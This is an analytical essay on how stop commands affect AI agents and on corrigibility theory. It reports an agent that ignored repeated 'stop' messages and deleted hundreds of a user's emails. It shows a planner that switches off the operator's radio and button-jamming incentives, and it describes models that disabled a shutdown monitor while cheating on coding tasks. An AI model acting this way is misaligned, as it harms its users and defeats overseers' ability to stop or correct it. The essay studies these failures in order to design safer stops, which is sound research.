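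A harness also has to stop more than the tool in use. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that no tool starts and no request goes to the model after the harness accepts a stop. The harness must also stop any helper agents and withdraw open requests for approval. Otherwise, presumably, someone could click "approve" later and set off an action from the cancelled turn. In the harness the paper describes, a stop that arrives during the wait before a retry counts as a failure. BDI languages show why that is risky, since failure prompts many of those agents to try something else.

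Cancelling one task can also let the next one go ahead. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a coordinating model divides a job into a graph of subtasks and can cancel one that is going wrong. The cancelled subtask stays in the graph, and subtasks that were waiting for it may proceed. If Alice's assistant worked this way and the coordinator cancelled the clearance subtask, the assistant might submit the paper without clearance, as it could in Jason. The coordinator's instructions therefore tell it to rewrite the later steps as well.

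### The deleted inbox

These possible causes are hard to tell apart in real incidents. The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through a messaging app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails.

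Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's screenshot. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

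According to Yue, the deletions began because her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its context by condensing older material. Her instruction to wait was lost, but the agent kept the task of tidying the inbox.

It is less clear why the agent didn't stop. It was still issuing new commands, so a single long-running process doesn't fully explain it. Yue's messages may have been waiting for the agent to finish its turn, which would fit Willison's description of the screenshot, since he mentions no reply to them. Tom's Hardware reports that readers also suggested OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All of Yue's messages contained other words, so they may not have triggered it. The model may also have read the messages and continued anyway.

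If the agent did not read the messages, it kept its goal only because nothing had acted to remove it. Either way, the incident is poor evidence of rerouting, because none of Yue's messages is known to have stopped a plan that the agent then replaced.

Tom's Hardware adds that the agent later edited its MEMORY.md file, whose contents survive compaction. Saving an instruction there keeps it from being lost, but can also make it hard to withdraw. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five agent memory systems, each loaded with a revoked policy and its replacement. The systems mark old entries as invalid instead of deleting them, but by default none enforced the mark. When an agent searched its memory, the old policy could rank above the new one, and agents acted on the old policy. The tests used policies, but a withdrawn goal in the same kind of memory could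 presumably return the same way.

### Giving the goal a record that a user can withdraw

Zhang and colleagues tried to handle changing requests by keeping an explicit list of what the user currently wants. After each message, a language model updates the list. When the user withdraws a requirement, the model removes that item and any conclusions that depended on it. The harness then inserts the list just before the user's latest message.

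Zhang and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing harnesses that only condensed the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. However, they could not show that the list did better than an ordinary recap that used as many model calls and as much text.

Even with a correct list of the final requirements, the score reached only 0.549, far below the 0.778 for a single message. The old conversation was still in the context. In a BDI program, a deleted goal no longer affects the choice of plan unless something adds it again, but a language model can go on responding to text about a goal that is no longer on the list.

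Pro-Memory, the system described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a BDI agent's set of intentions. It stores each pending intention with an objective, an optional condition for acting on it, a note of whether it recurs, and links to the messages that support it. It leaves the choice of action until later. For example, if a user asks the agent to share some slides once they have been approved, Pro-Memory stores the intention to share them, and the agent waits until the approval arrives to decide how to share them.

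If the user cancels a request, a language model should judge the resulting intention "invalidated". Pro-Memory then removes it from the set, even if it is a recurring intention, which would otherwise remain after each success. The old request should not be able to recreate the intention, because a new intention must cite a message that has just arrived. This is a sensible protection against re-adoption that CANPLAN2's cleaning robot lacked.

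But the underlying agent also proposes actions that don't come from stored intentions, and Pro-Memory gives these priority. A final review can block an action that conflicts with a stored intention's conditions, but it can't reject an unrelated one just because no stored intention supports it. If the old request is still in the agent's context, the agent might propose sharing the slides anyway, and the review would have to block it.

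With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro-Memory reduced the false-alarm rate on a test of delayed tasks from 22.5% to 10%. This rate covers unwanted actions in general, so it doesn't measure how often the system recognises that a goal has been withdrawn.

An explicit record can also make a goal more persistent. *Use and Disuse* (2026) has a language model keep a stack of intentions, each with a reason and a condition for ending it. The instructions define an intention as a purpose and treat tool calls as means. After a setback, "the attempt failed, the purpose stands", and the model adds a recovery step beneath the intention. An interruption that looks like a setback would therefore leave the goal in place. The intention ends when the purpose is achieved or can no longer be pursued, so a designer should add the user's withdrawal as a third case. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical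 proposal, could include this case because it gives each intention a condition for persisting and one for terminating. It also counts a dormant intention as a standing commitment, so an inactive agent may still be committed to its goal.

Another approach puts the language model inside a BDI program. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which builds on Jason and uses a language model to update the agent's beliefs and select its intentions. A designer could in principle remove a goal from such an agent with Jason's commands, which would have the same effects and gaps as in any Jason program. The user's message would still have to be matched to the right command. If the language model interpreted "leave the paper for now" as a request to suspend the submission, Jason would carry out the suspension correctly even if Alice had meant to withdraw the goal.

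## Does the choice of target make an agent corrigible?

A stop command that targets the right record can end the work an operator objects to, but corrigibility requires more. Soares and colleagues also require that the agent have no incentive to prevent or provoke the command, and that any agents it creates obey the command. No choice of target guarantees all of this. The target largely determines whether the agent complies, but whether the agent tries to prevent the command depends on how it chooses its plans.

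### What counts as complying

If an operator interrupts an agent's plan to take the train home, the agent may take the bus instead, because it still has the goal of going home. It has obeyed an order to drop the plan, but would have failed to obey an order to shut down. Withdrawing the goal works better for shutdown, at least until something restores the goal.

Choosing the right target for withdrawal doesn't settle what the agent should do before it stops. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has started to construct a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days. This is the choice between dropping a goal and aborting it. The law doesn't settle this either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires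 high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state" but rarely gives enough detail to determine what a safe state is.

### Rerouting and resistance

An agent resists when it does something because that makes a stop less likely or less effective. The agent that took the bus in the rain was only rerouting, since it would have done the same if the trains had been late. An agent that took the same bus to avoid a stop order it expected at the station would be resisting, though an observer would see no difference.

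One test of corrigibility is whether the agent would act differently if it knew that stops had no effect on it. Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal applies this test to updates, meaning any orders that change or end the agent's goal. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same when updates sent through approved channels are certain to leave the goal in place. Behaviour alone may not show whether a goal meets this definition. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, tests language models with shutdown requests at different points in a task, but a model that carries on could be doing so for several reasons.

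An agent that relies on a plan library usually passes Hudson's test, because it can do only what its programmer wrote. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, describe a library with three ways to travel to the office: drive if the agent has a car, cycle if it has a bicycle, or walk. None of these plans includes a step such as disconnecting the operator's radio, so the agent will not try that, however often someone stops it.

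Other BDI agents also have a planner, a component that works out new sequences of actions from a model of what each action does. Meneguzzi and de Silva note that the agent can use it to make up a plan when no ready-made one has worked, or to look for a way to make a plan's context condition true.

The second use can defeat a safeguard. Suppose every plan for going home has the condition "the operator has not told me to stop". Once the condition is false, a planning agent may search for an action that makes it true again, such as deleting the operator's message. The designer must ensure that no action available to the planner can change this condition.

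### A planner that foresees the stop

A small example shows how resistance can arise without any goal of self-preservation. It uses STRIPS, the planning language in Meneguzzi and de Silva's survey. STRIPS represents a state of the world as a set of facts. Each action requires certain facts to hold, removes some facts and adds others. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal.

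The agent is at the office and its goal is "at home". Its radio is on, and the operator can reach it only by radio. The agent is active, meaning it is still working towards the goal, and it is allowed to take the train. It chooses the shortest plan, and prefers the train if two plans are equally short.

| Action | Facts needed | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the station | At the office, active | At the office | At the station |
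| Take the train | At the station, active, train allowed | At the station | At home |
| Take the bus | At the station, active | At the station | At home |
| Switch off the radio | Radio on, active | Radio on | Radio off |

With this model, the agent walks to the station and takes the train. If the operator radios a stop order on the way, the agent's interpreter can obey it, but the planner did not account for the order because the model contains no such event.

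Now suppose the designer makes the model more accurate by including the order that the operator will send as soon as the agent reaches the station, provided the radio is on. The designer therefore replaces the walk with two versions. With the radio off, the walk works as before. With the radio on, it also removes the fact "train allowed" if the order halts the train plan, or the fact "active" if the order withdraws the goal.

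| Order in the action model | Shortest plan that ends at home |
|---|---|
| None | Walk to the station, take the train |
| Halts the train plan | Walk to the station, take the bus |
| Withdraws the goal | Switch off the radio, walk to the station, take the train |

In the last case, the agent cuts off its operator by switching off the radio before setting out. It does this because every plan in the model that ends at home includes switching off the radio, although nobody gave it a goal about radios or about staying active.

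The example also shows a drawback of the deeper targets. An order that only halts the train plan costs this agent nothing, because the bus is just as quick, so it has no reason to avoid hearing the order. An order that withdraws the goal ends every route, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it. (Without the bus, it would switch off the radio in both cases.)

Making the commitment depend on the operator's wish does not remove the agent's reason to avoid losing its goal. The planner judges plans by the agent's current goal, which is to get home. If it predicts that the operator will change their mind at the station and that the agent will then drop the goal, the plan still fails because the agent won't get home. The agent can prevent this by avoiding finding out that the operator has changed their mind, or by keeping the operator from doing so.

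The designer might instead change the goal to "at home, or withdrawn". The shortest plan is then a single action, walking to the station with the radio on and receiving the order. This change removes the agent's reason to prevent the stop but gives it a reason to cause one.

A third option is to leave the operator out of the planner's model and have the interpreter obey any order that arrives. The agent then neither avoids the order nor seeks it. But it also has no reason to bring the radio, so if doing so took one extra action, the agent would leave the radio at the office and the operator could no longer reach the agent.

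### The four targets compared

The table applies the requirements to each target. A "library agent" has only ready-made plans, and none of them interferes with stop commands. A "planner" has a model that includes the stop.

| Target | Does the agent comply? | Reason to prevent the stop | Reason to cause the stop | Do agents it created stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running plan | Partly: it leaves the plan but may take another route | None for a library agent; little for a planner with another good route | Normally none | No: they have their own plans |
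| The goal | Yes, unless a higher goal or a rule brings the goal back | None for a library agent; strong for a planner, which loses every route | None, unless withdrawal counts as success | No: they keep their own copies of the goal |
| The commitment to the goal | Yes, if it learns of the operator's change of mind and has a rule for dropping the goal | None for a library agent; strong for a planner, which may try to preserve the operator's wish | None, unless withdrawal counts as success | Only if their goals carry the same condition and the news reaches them |
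| The intention structure | Yes, until its rules or new requests create goals again | None for a library agent; strongest for a planner, which loses all its goals | Normally none | No: their intentions are separate |

The library agent does well on prevention because it has no plan for preventing a stop. A programmer could change that by adding one, such as a plan that switches to a backup controller whenever the main one stops responding.

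Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement about causing a stop, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues were worried about a different case, in which an agent deliberately does harm so that its programmers will press the button. A designer can reasonably want an agent to report its own faults without creating any.

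Only a stop command that targets commitment has any prospect of reaching the agents that an agent creates. Hudson's informal account of the same work, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, distinguishes two ways to correct these created agents: the first agent can change their goals, or a human can do so directly. Many goals already give an agent a reason to keep control of the agents it creates, so correction by the first agent may arise without being designed in. Direct correction by a human is more dependable because it still works if the first agent has failed.

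### An agent with no plan to cancel

Soares and colleagues wrote their requirements for an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. It may calculate several steps ahead, but it works out the best action again after each new observation and has no commitment to its earlier plan. If the operator closes the station, the agent recalculates and may choose the bus, without needing a fallback rule or a reserve of plans.

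Withdrawing the goal from such an agent means changing its utility function, or designing the function to favour shutdown once someone presses a button. The agent judges any change to its utility function by the one it has at the time. Soares and colleagues show that a badly chosen utility for shutdown gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button.

Some invented numbers illustrate their argument. Suppose the agent scores 10 if nobody presses the button and it carries on normally, and *c* if someone presses the button and it shuts down. The chance of a press is 50%. Jamming the button would reduce that chance to 10%, but the effort would lower the score for carrying on to 9.

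- If *c* is 5, behaving normally is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and jamming the button is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. The agent jams the button whenever *c* is below 7.75.
- Suppose it could also provoke the operator, at the same cost, which would raise the chance of a press to 90%. If *c* is 12, behaving normally is worth 11 and provoking the operator is worth 11.7. The agent does this whenever *c* is above 10.25.

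The agent leaves the button alone when *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. The easier it is to interfere, the narrower this range becomes, until only 10 is safe. A designer can't simply fix *c* at 10, because the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery and then has much more to lose from shutdown.

*Utility indifference*, a technique adapted from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the agent's score for shutting down so that it always equals the score the agent expects from carrying on. The agent then obeys the button and will not give up any score to change the chance of a press. But if it writes software for heavy machinery, it also will not give up even a little score to make the machines respond to a shutdown command. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands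 heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 as well, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

Thorstad doubts that results of this kind show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed reliably prevents anyone from pressing it. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which would rather eat something it found on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request is also evidence that carrying on may turn out badly.

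This reply works for an agent that already cares about what people want. Such an agent would have a reason to leave the radio on, since an order would tell it something useful. But corrigibility is supposed to help when the agent's goals are wrong. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more neutral aim than specifying all of human value, because the system should stay open to correction if it goes astray. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and concludes that it should drug them. It would want to learn which drug works best, but would still resist shutdown.

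Thornley proposes giving an agent preferences only between futures of the same length, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its operation. Thorstad objects that such an agent may pass up a better outcome. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses the short game as often as the long one, however many coins the long game offers.

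### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in October 2025, proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts updates. Hudson presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The construction has four parts:

1. The agent can refuse updates at no cost. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update that arrives during the action and one that rejects it. Since refusing is free, the agent has no reason to pay for another way of avoiding updates.
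2. Both versions get the same basic score, which is the long-run reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused updates.
3. The accepting version gets a small bonus, δ. The agent receives it whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to cause one.
4. The agent considers only the score of its next action, and receives that score before carrying the action out. It can still act with the future in mind, because the score includes a long-run forecast.

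In symbols, for a state *s*, an action *a* and an original goal *G*:

R(s, a, refuse) = Q_G(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ

Q_G is the expected long-run reward under *G*. Applied to the radio example, with invented scores and δ = 2, the construction gives:

| Choice | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the station, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
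| Go straight to the station, accept updates | 4 | 12 |
| Switch off the radio first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Switch off the radio first, accept updates | 9 | 11 |

The original goal favours going straight to the station and refusing the order. The new goal favours the same route and accepting it.

Replacing one reward function with another changes the agent's goal but not its commitment strategy, because it adds no rule about when to give a goal up. An agent with the new goal accepts the order because accepting scores highest at that moment.

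Hudson proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent performs as well under the new goal as under the original until the first update signal arrives. The agent will also let an operator override an action halfway through. Covering helpers and successors requires an extension, in which the agent can refuse updates on their behalf and is penalized for creating any agent that is not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but Hudson concedes that nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent.

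Hudson tested the idea in a simple grid where the route to a target crosses two tiles. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time unless the agent has pressed a button to disable it, and only one tile is an approved shutdown channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the new goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active, and in 92% when the unapproved tile was already off. Both figures are close to the 90% rate at which the signal is sent, and no other training method reached 10%.

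By comparison, agents that Hudson made unable to refuse learned to disable the approved signal before reaching it. They did so in 62.5% of runs with both tiles active and in almost 80% with only the approved tile active. Forcing an agent to comply therefore gave it a reason to prevent the order, as in the radio example.

An experiment with language models is less convincing. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when a prompt described the new goal. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually doing it, so the drop mainly shows that they followed an instruction. Training a language model on the new goal would be a better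 test.

The guarantees also have gaps. The new goal discourages the agent from preventing an update only when doing so requires it to give something up. In the informal account, Hudson adds that the argument assumes that agents choose actions for what they cause, and that not everyone expects advanced systems to reason this way. A reader objected that the agent must first learn the long-run scores under its original, uncorrected goal, which may be feasible only in a simulation. Hudson suggests starting from a model that already predicts the world well, but agrees that training outside a simulation is difficult.

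### The case for stopping only the plan

Plan-level interruption does badly on compliance, but it is fast, and the operator doesn't need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone who sees a robot about to reverse into a ladder can halt the movement without finding out whether the robot is cleaning, delivering or going to charge. Interrupting the plan is also right when the operator objects to the means but still wants the result, as with the rover that had to inspect the barrels while avoiding radiation.

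Interruption also gives a planner the weakest reason to resist, as long as the planner has other routes to its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that people can repeatedly interrupt certain learning algorithms without distorting what the algorithms learn. This also favours interruption for those algorithms, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. Hudson notes that it also requires the agent's picture of the world to leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals, so an agent that knows about its own off switch doesn't meet the condition. This is the same remedy as keeping the operator out of the planner's model.

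A simple stop is also easier to entrust to many people. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission or expertise because stopping is generally safe. Yet when a man became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes and nobody pressed the button. If people don't press a marked button, they are unlikely to do better with a command that makes them identify the right goal in a goal tree.

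A mistaken or forged withdrawal often does more damage than a pause, which is an argument for interruption. A forged order to abort the submission, for instance, could make Alice miss her deadline. Hudson also warns that an agent that readily accepts new goals could serve a few people's private interests, and therefore limits the guarantee to designated channels. An agent indifferent to every kind of shutdown would be easy for an adversary to manipulate.

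But halting a plan doesn't pause the work, since the agent may be on its way to the bus stop one step later. To pause the work, the operator has to suspend the goal, which is easier to reverse than withdrawing it. The risk of forgery is therefore a good reason to let more people suspend a goal than withdraw it, but not to rely on interrupting plans.

Stopping a plan but leaving its goal in place can also do damage. A forged withdrawal might make Alice miss a conference, but if her manager halts only the clearance plan and the paper comes out anyway, nobody can make it confidential again.
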